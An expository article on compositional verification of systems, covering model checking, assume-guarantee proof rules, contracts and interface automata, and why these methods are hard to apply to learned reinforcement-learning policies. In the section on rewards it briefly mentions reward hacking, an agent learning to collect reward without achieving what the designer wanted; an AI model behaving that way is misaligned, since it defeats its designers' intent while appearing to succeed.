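# Compositional verification and why it has been slow to reach reinforcement learning

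## What does it mean to verify a system part by part, and what is different about a learned policy?

Compositional verification is a family of methods for proving that a system built from several parts behaves correctly. Each part, or component, has its own specification and proof, and a further argument combines those proofs into a proof about the whole. Monolithic verification instead analyzes the whole system at once. Computer scientists have worked on the compositional approach since the early 1980s, mostly for programs, communication protocols and circuits. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act, now produces other kinds of components, such as controllers for robots and cars. Engineers who build systems from these learned components would like the same kind of proofs, but progress in applying compositional methods to them has been slow.

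### States, traces and specifications

Verification starts from a model of the system, usually a transition system. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the possible moves between states under each action, and the states in which a run may begin. Each state also has labels, which are simple facts that are true in that state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot in a building with two offices, a conference room, a storage room and a break room. The labels record which room the robot is in and whether the conference room is busy.

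A trace is the sequence of states, or of their labels, in one run. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, the robot leaves the storage room, reaches the first office at step 6 and the second at step 16, and returns to the first at step 26. It keeps alternating between the two offices forever and visits the break room at some point.

A specification separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". The office robot must keep revisiting both offices forever, never be in the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A system satisfies a specification if every trace it can produce is acceptable, so one unacceptable trace is enough to show that it does not.

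"Never in the busy conference room" is a safety property (nothing bad ever happens), and "eventually in the break room" is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions, treating a property as a set of infinite traces. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. Once the robot has walked in on a meeting, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. A robot that has wandered for a million steps without seeing the break room may still reach it, so no finite observation can show a violation. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. "In the break room within 50 steps" is violated once the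 robot has taken 50 steps without getting there, whatever it does next.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for instance, means that a program never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and that it does stop (liveness). The division matters in practice because the two kinds need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no bad states, and has no transition leading out of it. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs but cannot fall forever, so the good event must eventually happen.

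### Model checking and the state explosion

A computer can check a model that has finitely many states. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed this method, called model checking, in the early 1980s, and Joseph Sifakis independently arrived at essentially the same idea. To check a simple safety property, the program starts from the initial states, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a bad state, the path to that state is a counterexample, which an engineer can read and use for debugging. If the search finishes without reaching one, the property holds in every run of the model. In *Model Checking*, an account of the field for their 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis report that for one widely used temporal logic the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the state graph and the length of the formula.

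The state graph can be too large to check. A joint state records the state of every component, so a system of n components with m states each can have up to m^n joint states. Ten components of 100 states each can have 10^20, which would take a computer more than three thousand years to examine at a billion states a second. Emerson estimated that basic state-by-state checking can handle about a million states, a number that three such components can already reach. This growth is called the state explosion problem. *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (Berezin, Campos and Clarke, 1998) names the parallel composition of interacting processes as its primary cause.

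Some systems with more than 10^20 states can still be verified, however. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, did this without listing the states individually. They stored whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact way of writing logical formulas, and operated on the sets directly. Later refinements handled more than 10^120 states. The approach works when the system has a regular structure that the diagrams can represent compactly, as many circuits do. It fails on others, such as ordinary multipliers, where the diagram for one of the output bits grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the variables. Clarke and his co-laureates note that no method can avoid the state explosion in the worst case.

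Compositional verification tries to avoid building the joint state graph. Ten separate checks of 100 states each come to 1,000 states. But a component seldom behaves well in every possible environment (everything it interacts with, including the other components). A receiver may decode messages correctly only if the sender waits for an acknowledgement before sending the next one. That receiver fails when checked against a sender that might do anything. So the proof about the receiver has to assume that the sender waits, and somebody then has to prove that it does. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The assumption makes each check larger. If it takes five states to describe, a check of 100 states may become one of 500, and the ten checks together may come to 5,000, still far fewer than the 10^20 states of the joint graph. But a short assumption may not exist, and if one does, somebody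 has to find it. Sifakis wrote of compositional methods in general that the state of the art "does not meet our initial expectations".

### Two ways of putting parts together

Components can run one after another or at the same time, and splitting up the proof brings a different benefit in each case.

In sequential composition, one component finishes and the next takes over. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) treats a small autonomous racing car this way, with a separate controller for each kind of track segment, such as a straight or a left turn, and a separate check for each controller. The checks combine into a proof about the whole track only if each controller leaves the car in a state from which the next one can start safely. The states do not multiply, because only one controller is meant to run at a time. However, verification tools for neural networks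 depend on approximations whose error grows with the length of the run, so it helps to split the track into segments and keep each proof short.

In parallel composition, the components run at the same time and interact. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives the example of a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. In such models, the components take some steps together, such as passing a message, and the rest independently, in any order. The number of joint states multiplies as components are added, so checking one component at a time could save the most work in this kind of composition.

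### Reinforcement learning in the same terms

Reinforcement learning also starts from states and actions, but the outcome of an action can be random. Its standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP), gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. In the office building, the action "north" might move the robot one square north with probability 0.9 and leave it where it is with probability 0.1, because the wheels sometimes slip. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the robot draws an action.

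A policy chooses the actions that an MDP leaves open. Verification researchers use other names for the same object, and Mertens and colleagues list "strategy", "scheduler" and "adversary" as synonyms for "policy". A verifier who doesn't know how actions will be chosen has to allow for every scheduler, including the worst, whereas someone training a robot is looking for one good policy. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens. The probability of any finite run is then found by multiplying, for every step, the policy's probability of choosing the action and the MDP's probability of moving to the next state.

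The learner usually knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. In Jothimurugan's formulation, it has a simulator that can reset the system to its initial state, or take an action and return a next state drawn according to those probabilities. During training, the learner tries actions many times and adjusts the policy towards those that earned more reward, a number attached to each transition. The usual goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. When there are too many states for a table, the policy is a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, and training sets those weights.

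A policy can be optimal for a reward and still violate the specification. Suppose the office robot earns 1 for reaching the break room, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. The short route goes through the conference room and takes 6 steps, which makes the reward worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The route around it takes 10 steps, for a value of about 0.39. The designer, who does not want meetings disturbed, adds a penalty for entering the conference room while it is busy, which happens at step 3 on the short route. If the penalty is smaller than about 0.25, the best policy still goes through the meeting. In the temporal-logic version, breaking the rule is a violation however many steps it saves. Designers can raise the penalty, but with several goals and constraints in one sum, it is hard to know how far. Jothimurugan names this as a central weakness of rewards, along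 with reward hacking, where an agent learns to collect reward without achieving what the designer wanted.

### What is different about a learned policy

In the classical setting, engineers first specify what a component should do, then build it to that specification, and it stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. The specification tends to outlive any particular implementation. Starting from a specification suits compositional proofs, because proving something about one component requires roughly the information about the others that their specifications already contain.

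Optimisation produces a learned policy as a set of weights, with no statement of what the policy guarantees or under which conditions. The policy may choose its actions at random, and even if it does not, its environment usually responds with some randomness, so the useful claim is often a bound on a probability rather than a proof that a property always holds. Small probabilities of failure also build up over a run. A policy that avoids a violation with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, gets through 1,000 steps without one only about 37% of the time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that a policy shapes the states it will meet later. A slightly odd action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action may be worse, so a policy that passes a check at every step can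 still fail over a long run.

Retraining a policy may shift every weight in the network a little, and nothing in the procedure confines the effect to the situations the engineers wanted to improve. A proof about the old network therefore does not by itself apply to the new one, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug can usually point to the lines that changed and argue that the rest of the proof stands. If other components relied on something the old policy happened to do, their proofs are in doubt as well.

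Learned policies differ from ordinary software in degree. Ordinary software also changes, often every week, and much of it has never had a useful specification. A policy with frozen weights is as fixed as any program, and engineers can make it deterministic by always choosing its highest-scoring action. They can also write the specification first and train the policy towards it, as Jothimurugan does. But classical verification could often start from a stable component with a stated purpose, whereas with a learned policy somebody has to hold the policy fixed and state its purpose.

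Learned policies are hard to verify part by part for several reasons. Probabilistic guarantees are harder to combine than yes-or-no results. Someone has to write or infer a contract (an assumption paired with a guarantee) for each component that lacks one. Proving properties of even a single neural network takes a lot of computation. When policies run in sequence, each must end in a state that the next can handle. When they run at the same time, they are part of each other's environment, and, as Marzari and colleagues note, the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For agents built on language models, even defining the states is hard.

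## How do assume-guarantee proofs work, and when may two parts vouch for each other?

Assume-guarantee reasoning grew out of a method for programs that run alone. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced a kind of claim about programs, now usually written {P} S {Q}. It means that if the precondition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Two such claims combine when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. If {P} S1 {Q} and {Q} S2 {R} both hold, so does {P} S1; S2 {R}, where the semicolon means that S2 runs after S1.

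This fails when another program can change the same variables. Suppose S1 leaves x at 5 and S2 divides by x. A third program running in parallel may set x to 0 just after S1 finishes. Susan Owicki and David Gries proposed in 1976 to prove each parallel program correct on its own, and then to check that no step of one program invalidates a condition in another's proof. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), objected that this check comes too late, because it needs the finished code of all the programs. A failure may then reveal a mistaken assumption that people have already built on.

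Jones had begun to treat interference in a 1981 thesis, *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference*. The 1983 paper makes it part of the specification. A component gets a rely-condition, which limits the changes that others may make to shared variables, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes that it may make itself. Both conditions compare an earlier state with a later one. Jones's example is a search for the lowest position in an array whose entry passes some test. Several tasks search different parts of the array, and a shared variable t holds the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on the others never to raise t and never to alter its part of the array. It changes t only to lower it, and only to a position whose entry passes the test. The tasks can coexist because each one's guarantee implies what the others rely on, and a designer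 can check this before anyone writes the code. The method did not yet handle deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever.

*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) also specified each component by a pair of assertions modelled on pre- and postconditions, for components that communicate only through messages. *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (Pnueli, 1985) applied the approach in temporal logic, which suits components that are meant to run forever and so never reach a postcondition.

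### The triple and the asymmetric rule

The modern notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, where M is a component, A an assumption and G a guarantee. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) defines it to mean that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies G. In terms of traces, every trace that M allows and that satisfies A also satisfies G. Unlike Hoare's precondition, which describes only the state at the start, A describes the environment's behaviour during the whole run.

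For finite-state components and safety properties, a model checker can decide whether a triple holds. It runs M in parallel with a small automaton for A and another that enters an error state at the first violation of G. The triple holds if no path leads to the error state. The check includes only the assumption about the system's other components, not the components themselves. Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, let the user write the assumption either as a formula or as a finite-state model, whichever is shorter.

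The simplest way to combine two components is the asymmetric rule:

- M1 satisfies A, whatever its environment does.
- ⟨A⟩ M2 ⟨G⟩ holds.
- Therefore M1 and M2, running in parallel, satisfy G.

The proof is short. The traces of the whole system are exactly those that both M1 and M2 allow. M1 allows any such trace, so the trace satisfies A. Since M2 also allows the trace and the trace satisfies A, the triple implies that it satisfies G. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, point out that this closely follows Hoare's rule, with A as the condition in the middle. The argument extends to a chain of any number of components, each supplying the assumption for the next.

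Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small communication channel. Its Input component repeats the sequence "input, send, ack", and its Output component repeats "send, output, ack". The two components perform "send" and "ack" together, and each performs its remaining action alone. The system's inputs and outputs should alternate, starting with an input.

Input cannot ensure this alone, because it has no control over when outputs happen. The assumption is that exactly one output occurs between each send and the next ack, and none at any other time. Output satisfies this because it can only repeat send, output, ack. Under the assumption, Input's cycle becomes input, send, output, ack, so inputs and outputs alternate. Both checks succeed, so by the rule the whole channel has this property.

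If we weaken the assumption to *at least* one output between send and ack, Output still satisfies it, but the check on Input fails. That check has to consider every trace the assumption allows, including *input, send, output, output*, which has two outputs for one input. The real Output never behaves like that, but the check uses the assumption in place of the real Output.

An assumption can also be too strong. Suppose it requires exactly one output between send and ack, and no more than 100 outputs in total. The check on Input succeeds, because it has fewer traces to consider than before. The check on Output fails, because Output can produce a 101st output. In the extreme case, an assumption that no trace satisfies makes every triple true, but no working component can meet it.

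The channel works correctly in all these cases, so a failed check may be due to a bad assumption rather than a bug. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that finite-state components with safety properties always have a weakest assumption, which admits exactly the environments in which the component keeps its guarantee. If the other component violates this assumption, the system violates the property. Engineers traditionally wrote assumptions by hand, but learning algorithms can now search for them.

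### Two components that rely on each other

The asymmetric rule needs one component that satisfies A with no assumption of its own. When components exchange messages back and forth, often none of them does. Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* (2006), use a rule that gives every component an assumption and still avoids circularity. Each component must satisfy G under its own assumption, and every trace that violates G must satisfy at least one of the assumptions. If the system had a trace that violated G, that trace would satisfy some component's assumption. That component also allows the trace, so the trace would have to satisfy G, which is a contradiction. The second condition is an extra check that involves all the assumptions together.

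Designers tend to argue more directly that each of two parts works if the other does. The corresponding rule is that if ⟨G2⟩ M1 ⟨G1⟩ and ⟨G1⟩ M2 ⟨G2⟩ both hold, then M1 and M2 together satisfy G1 and G2. This rule is unsound, and Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003) gives a short counterexample. Suppose both components can do anything, and G1 and G2 are the same property G. Both triples are then true, because each means only that if G holds, G holds, but the system can still violate G.

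Some circular arguments are valid. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, distinguish valid ones from invalid ones using an example of two components that copy each other. In a version where both move at every step, components C and D start at 0, and each then outputs whatever the other output at the previous step.

The claim to prove is that both outputs are always 0. C's output stays 0 if D's does, and vice versa. Induction over time makes this circular argument valid. Both outputs start at 0, and if both have been 0 up to step n, each component copies a 0 at step n + 1. Equivalently, if an output ever differed from 0, then at the first step where this happened, the component responsible would have had a 0 to copy, which is a contradiction.

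The reasoning fails for the claim that both outputs will eventually be 1. If D ever outputs 1, C outputs 1 one step later, and vice versa, so both triples are true. But the system outputs 0 forever. The argument about a first failure does not apply, because no particular step violates "eventually 1". Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant".

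### What makes circular reasoning sound

Even for safety properties, the plain triple is too weak to support the induction. A trace in which both outputs jump to 1 at step 5 satisfies "if D's output is always 0, then C's output is always 0", because D's output is not always 0. It satisfies the same claim with C and D swapped for the same reason. So both implications can hold on a trace in which both guarantees fail.

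Abadi and Lamport therefore require a component to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its environment keeps the assumption. Since D's output was 0 up to step 4, C's must still be 0 at step 5, so the simultaneous jump is impossible. The plain implication, which Abadi and Lamport had used in earlier work, also allows traces in which a component breaks its guarantee at step 5 and the environment breaks the assumption only at step 9. No real component could exploit this, because it would have to predict what its environment will do. The stronger form thus demands nothing extra of implementers, and it makes the proof rules simpler.

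The assumptions must also be safety properties. In Abadi and Lamport's theorem, each assumption must follow from the combined safety parts of all the components' guarantees. The guarantees may include liveness properties, but other components cannot assume those in the circular argument. If a component needs its environment to keep responding, Abadi and Lamport recommend moving that condition into the guarantee, which then requires progress only as long as the environment responds.

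Their theorem also lets engineers replace an abstract specification with a more detailed program, one component at a time. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Process A subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and process B subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In a more realistic version, A first copies b into a private variable, then compares and subtracts. If b changed in between, A might subtract an outdated value, so its proof needs the assumption that b does not change while a is larger. B's abstract specification guarantees this, and A's guarantees the matching assumption for B. Engineers can therefore verify each detailed process using the other's abstract specification, without analyzing the two detailed processes together.

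Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce the induction to two checks on each component. A safe state and an input that meets the assumption must lead to a safe next state, and every safe state must produce an output that meets the guarantee. A separate check on the wiring shows that the parts' guarantees, together with any assumption about the system's outside inputs, imply the parts' assumptions. The one-step delay is built in because a component's output depends only on its stored state, not on its input at the same step. The framework also covers partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent sees only part of the state, but Capucci and Myers leave an implementation for model checking to future work.

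Some systems have no such delay. In a circuit, an output may depend on an input within the same clock step. A rule that Namjoshi and Trefler take from work by Kenneth McMillan in 1999 handles these cases, and it is sound for liveness properties too. The user orders the properties that should hold at every moment, with no infinite descent. The proof of each property may assume any of the listed properties at earlier moments, but only those lower in the order at the present moment. If any property failed, there would be a first moment of failure and, among the properties that failed then, one that was lowest in the order. Everything its proof assumed would be true, so it could not have failed.

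This rule correctly rejects the bad argument about the copying components. Here the two properties are "C will output 1, now or later" and the same for D. The property lower in the order must be proved at the first moment without any assumption, because there are no earlier moments and nothing is below it. But neither C nor D can be proved to ever output 1 on its own.

### Which true facts can a rule prove?

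A rule must be sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. It is also complete if, with the right assumptions, it can prove every true statement of the kind it deals with, though it is harder to say how much completeness matters.

The asymmetric rule is complete because the user can always take a full description of M1 as the assumption. M1 satisfies it trivially, and the remaining check on M2 is then a check of the whole system. Every true property therefore has a proof of this kind, but the proof saves no work. Abadi and Lamport wrote that the completeness of their own theorems was "of no significance", and Lamport later titled a paper on the subject *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. The two had explained that decomposition helps only when each component works correctly under a simple assumption.

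Incompleteness can matter more, because a user may search for a proof that does not exist. Namjoshi and Trefler show that McMillan's rule, as they state it, is incomplete. In their example, two components juggle four tokens. At every step, the token in a component's left hand moves to its right hand, and the token in its right hand moves to the other component's left hand. All four hands start full, so they stay full. The goal is to prove that both left hands are always full. The rule allows only the properties being proved as assumptions, and these mention only left hands. But whether a left hand will be full at the next step depends on the other component's right hand now, so neither component's check can succeed. The proof succeeds if the user adds to the goal that both right hands are always full.

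Namjoshi and Trefler also find a gap in Abadi and Lamport's rule. In their example, one process repeatedly copies y into x. The other repeatedly sets y to true and clears it only once x is true, so x is true infinitely often. Proving this requires assuming, for the first process, that y keeps becoming true, which is a liveness property. The rule accepts only assumptions that follow from the safety parts of the specifications, and here those parts allow any behavior. The counterexample contradicts Abadi and Lamport's remark about completeness, at least for the rule as Namjoshi and Trefler restate it.

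Namjoshi and Trefler fix the problem with a circular rule that lets the user add a helper property for each component, such as "my right hand is full". They prove that the rule is sound and complete, and that the helpers need to mention only shared variables, provided that any assumption about the outside world also mentions only those. This helps most when the components share few variables.

They also show how to convert any proof by their circular rule into an asymmetric one, and vice versa. For the copying components, the asymmetric assumption is that C outputs 0 at each step if D has output 0 at every earlier step. C satisfies this on its own. Under this assumption, D's outputs are all 0, so C's are too. Asymmetric rules can therefore prove everything that circular rules can. Circular rules are mainly useful because they let people write a proof the way they think about the design.

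Maier reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that no compositional circular rule can be both sound and complete, but his definition of completeness does not allow for inventing helper properties. He considers rules with a side condition, and completeness requires that condition to hold whenever the two triples and the conclusion are all true. To be compositional, the condition must depend only on a fixed number of yes-or-no facts about each component, each checked on that component alone.

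The proof uses a large family of components. Each member has one bad trace that no other member allows, and all shared traces are good. Two different members running together have no bad trace, because both must allow any joint trace, but a member running with an identical copy of itself keeps its bad trace. If G is the property of having only good traces, the circular triples are trivially true in both cases, so the side condition has to accept every pair of different members and reject every identical pair. But a fixed number of yes-or-no facts can distinguish only a limited number of components. In a large enough family, two different members match on all of these facts, so the condition cannot distinguish that pair from an identical one.

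The two results are compatible. A circular rule that only checks the components separately, using the properties already stated, will miss some valid arguments. Helper properties can let the rule cover those arguments, but someone has to think of these properties.

### What the rules take for granted

All these rules need a model of each component that includes everything it can do. The derivation of the asymmetric rule relies on every trace of M1 satisfying A. If engineers have only watched M1 run, even many times, they know this only for the traces they saw, and the proof does not cover the rest. Jones's method lets designers postpone the code, but someone must still prove that the finished code meets its specification. The rules also require the set of components to be fixed in advance.

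The components need a shared alphabet of events, and each event must mean the same thing to all of them. In the channel, Input and Output take a step together because both call it "ack". If Output called it "done", they would no longer do so. The alphabet also limits what an assumption can express. Assumptions about Output can mention only send, output and ack, so if Output also slowed down the computer on which Input runs, no assumption could describe the effect. Namjoshi and Trefler also require that some joint step is always possible. Without that condition, two components that block each other would have no infinite traces, so every claim about all their infinite traces would be true.

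Finally, the rules work only with yes-or-no answers, and a single unacceptable trace makes the answer no. If M1 meets the assumption made about it in only 99.9% of runs, it fails its check, and the asymmetric rule yields no conclusion about the system, not even that G holds in 99.9% of runs. Induction over time has the same problem, because each step requires all the guarantees to have held at every earlier step.

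## What do contracts and interface theories add to a proof rule?

An assume-guarantee rule combines proofs about particular components, but engineers often have to make decisions before those components exist. A carmaker may order a speed sensor from one supplier and a cruise controller from another, and nobody runs them together until both arrive. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) cite a 2008 industry survey in which 63% of automotive tasks in integration, testing and verification ran late, against about 30% in architecture design and specification. They attribute many such problems to specifications that leave out the conditions under which a part will be used.

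A contract puts those conditions into the specification, as an assumption paired with a guarantee. Bertrand Meyer popularised the word in software engineering for the preconditions and postconditions of individual procedures. Jones's rely- and guarantee-conditions already let designers check, before writing any code, that programs sharing variables would work together. Contract theory generalises this to any kind of component and adds an algebra that lets engineers compare two contracts, compute the contract of an assembled system, or work out what a missing part has to do.

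### Contracts as sets of traces

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the definitions in a compact form. They start from the set of all conceivable traces over the system's variables. A component is the set of traces it can produce. A contract C = (A, G) is a pair of sets of traces, where A is the assumption and G the guarantee:

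- C allows an environment if all of the environment's traces are in A.
- A component M implements C if, in every environment that C allows, M and the environment together produce only traces in G.

Checking a single component against a contract is nothing new, because M implements C exactly when the triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ holds. But unlike the triple, the contract does not mention M. It defines a set of acceptable implementations and a set of acceptable environments, and a proof that uses only the contract covers all of them.

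Two contracts can look different and still have the same implementations and environments. Suppose a contract guarantees (G) that a sensor's error stays within 1 m/s, assuming (A) that the speed never exceeds 30 m/s. The contract doesn't restrict an implementation on traces where the speed exceeds 30 m/s, so adding those traces to G doesn't change which implementations satisfy it. Adding every trace outside A to G is called saturation, and it turns G into "G or not A". The saturated guarantee is the largest one with the same meaning, and each contract has exactly one saturated form. The formulas below assume that the contracts are saturated.

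### Refinement and composition

Refinement defines when one contract can replace another. C refines C′ if every implementation of C also implements C′, and C allows every environment that C′ allows. For saturated contracts, this means that C has a weaker assumption (A contains A′) and a stronger guarantee (G is contained in G′).

Composition gives the contract of a system built from implementations of C1 and C2. Incer and his co-authors define it as the most refined contract that meets three conditions, for all implementations M1 and M2 and every environment E that the composed contract allows:

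- M1 and M2 together implement the composed contract.
- C2 allows the environment consisting of M1 and E.
- C1 allows the environment consisting of M2 and E.

They credit Abadi and Lamport with the principle behind these conditions. The resulting contract has this form:

- Guarantee: G1 and G2.
- Assumption: (A1 and A2), or not (G1 and G2).

The composed contract guarantees both G1 and G2, but its assumption is weaker than A1 and A2 together. Part of A1 usually concerns the behaviour of M2, and M2's guarantee may already ensure it. Traces that violate G1 or G2 cannot occur in a system built from correct implementations, so the environment has to prevent only those traces on which both guarantees hold but A1 or A2 fails.

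### A sensor and a controller

Suppose the carmaker writes these two contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | speed never above 30 m/s | error never above 1 m/s |
| Controller | error never above 2 m/s | speed never above 25 m/s |

After saturation, only two kinds of trace satisfy both guarantees. On a normal trace, the error stays within 1 m/s and the speed within 25 m/s. On a double-failure trace, the speed exceeds 30 m/s at some point and the error exceeds 2 m/s at some point, so neither component's assumption holds and neither is bound by its original guarantee. If the speed exceeded 30 m/s but the error stayed within 2 m/s, for example, the controller's assumption would still hold, so the controller would violate its guarantee.

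The composed assumption therefore excludes only the double-failure traces. Under that assumption, the system guarantees an error of at most 1 m/s and a speed of at most 25 m/s.

Now suppose the carmaker needs a speed of at most 27 m/s, with no assumptions. The composed guarantee is strong enough, but refinement fails because the requirement allows every environment and the composed contract does not. Refinement should fail here, because the sensor and the controller each rely on the other's guarantee, as the two copying components did, and nothing in the contracts prevents both from failing at the same moment. The algebra turns this gap into an assumption about the environment, but no real environment could meet it, since the two components determine both the speed and the error.

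The carmaker can fix this with the induction over time from the copying example, by dropping both assumptions and moving the conditions into the guarantees. The new guarantees are that, at each step, the sensor's error is at most 1 m/s if the speed was at most 30 m/s at every earlier step, and the speed is at most 25 m/s if the error was at most 2 m/s at every earlier step. A double failure is then impossible. The composed contract has no assumption, a speed limit of 25 m/s and an error limit of 1 m/s, so it refines the requirement.

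A year later the supplier offers a new sensor, accurate to 0.5 m/s at speeds up to 40 m/s. Its contract refines the old one. Incer and his co-authors note that composition preserves refinement, so the carmaker only has to compare the two sensor contracts and doesn't have to redo the proof about the car. Another sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s, but only up to 20 m/s. Although it is ten times as accurate as the original sensor, its contract does not refine the original contract, because it guarantees nothing at 24 m/s, a speed the controller permits.

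The algebra also has a quotient operation, which takes a contract for the whole system and one for the part that already exists, and gives the least demanding contract for the missing part. Merging combines contracts that different teams wrote for the same component, such as one for its function and one for its power use. Composition is associative for these contracts, so an integrator can group the parts into subsystems in any way and get the same result.

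### Interface automata

The set-based definitions do not record which part of a system controls which variable, which is why the sensor and the controller could end up with an assumption that no environment can meet. Interface theories include this information in the specification. Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced the best-known one in *Interface Automata* (2001).

An interface automaton is a state machine whose transitions are inputs, outputs or internal steps. The component chooses its outputs and internal steps, and the environment chooses the inputs. A state may have no transition for some input, which means the designer assumes the environment will not send that input there. A single automaton thus contains both the assumption (in the inputs it leaves out) and the guarantee (in the outputs it can produce).

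In de Alfaro and Henzinger's example, a service sends messages over an unreliable network. If the network reports a lost message, the service retries once, and if the second attempt also fails, it outputs "fail". The user program that calls the service can accept "ok" but has no transition for "fail". When the two run together, the state in which the service is about to output "fail" is illegal, because one component can produce an output that the other cannot accept.

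De Alfaro and Henzinger optimistically define two components as compatible if at least one environment keeps them out of the illegal states. A pessimistic definition would make the two components in this example incompatible, because a bad enough network leads them into an error. The optimistic definition makes sense for a subsystem, because somebody still has to decide what to connect it to.

An algorithm checks whether such an environment exists. It first marks the illegal states. It then marks every state from which an output or internal step leads to a marked state, because the environment cannot prevent those steps, and repeats this until no more states can be marked. Finally, it deletes the marked states and all inputs that lead to them. The components are incompatible if the initial state is deleted.

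In the example, the only way into the illegal state is a second loss report, which is an input from the network. Pruning removes that input. The remaining automaton, which accepts one loss report per message but not two, is an assumption about the network that nobody had to write by hand. If the service could also give up through an internal timeout, the marking would spread back to the initial state, and no network could keep the pair out of the illegal state.

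Refinement must treat inputs and outputs differently. An implementation must accept every input that the specification accepts, and may produce only outputs that the specification permits. Plain trace inclusion would be wrong because it would let an implementation refuse inputs that its partners rely on sending. De Alfaro and Henzinger used alternating refinement, which compares the two automata state by state. The implementation must match each input of the specification, and the specification must match each output of the implementation. The implementation again has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. Replacing one of two compatible interfaces with a refinement keeps them compatible, provided the replacement introduces no new actions shared with the other.

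Interface automata are weaker than contracts in that they can rule out bad behaviour but cannot require progress. A component that accepts every input and never outputs anything satisfies any interface automaton specification, because it never produces a forbidden output. Modal interfaces, a later extension, mark some transitions as required in every implementation. Contracts over sets of infinite traces can include liveness properties without an extension.

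Contracts and interface theories have a common core. Benveniste, Henzinger and their co-authors define a contract abstractly as a set of implementations together with a set of environments, however an engineer writes it down. A contract is consistent if it has at least one implementation and compatible if it has at least one environment. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes this "meta-theory" as covering interface theories, modal interfaces and assume-guarantee contracts, so a theorem proved at this level holds for all of them. One such theorem supports independent development by showing that if each supplier implements its own contract, the assembled system implements the composed contract.

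### Computing with contracts

The exact formula for composition is awkward to use because the result contains signals that are internal to the system and gets longer with every operation. Earlier tools, such as OCRA and AGREE, mostly check refinements that a designer has already written out. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source tool that computes the contracts.

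Pacti avoids the long formulas by giving up exactness. The composed contract is the most refined one that describes the system, so any contract it refines also describes the system, but less precisely. Pacti looks for such a contract whose assumption mentions only the system's outside inputs and whose guarantee mentions only its outside inputs and outputs. Suppose one buffer accepts inputs up to 2, a second accepts inputs up to 1, and neither outputs more than it receives. If the first feeds the second, Pacti returns a contract that assumes an input of at most 1 and guarantees an output no larger than the input. This contract omits the signal between the buffers and applies the second buffer's limit to the outside input.

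The quotient, which describes what a missing part must do, works in a similar way. For example, if a system must turn an input i of at most 1 into an output of at most 2i + 1, and an existing part outputs at most 2i, Pacti computes that the missing part will receive at most 2 and may add at most 1 to what it receives.

Incer and colleagues applied the quotient to a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. The car has a controller and a learned object detector, and it must obey the pedestrian rule with a minimum probability that rises as the car gets closer. They used probabilistic model checking to estimate how the probability of obeying the rule depends on the detector's accuracy, then fitted a straight line as a lower bound. From that bound, Pacti computed that the detector must recognise pedestrians at least 96% of the time at distance 1 and about 70% of the time at distance 5. Pacti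 treats these probabilities as ordinary numbers, so all the probabilistic reasoning takes place before the contracts are written.

Results of this kind can overestimate the worst case. For a small digital filter, Pacti's bound on the rounding error was 0.769, while trying every possible input gave a true maximum of 0.688. The bound can be too high because each contract allows for its own worst case, and these may never occur together. But using contracts takes far less computation. *Early Design Exploration of Space System Scenarios Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* reports that Pacti analysed tens of thousands of combinations of operating sequences and requirements for a small spacecraft visiting an asteroid in just over a minute.

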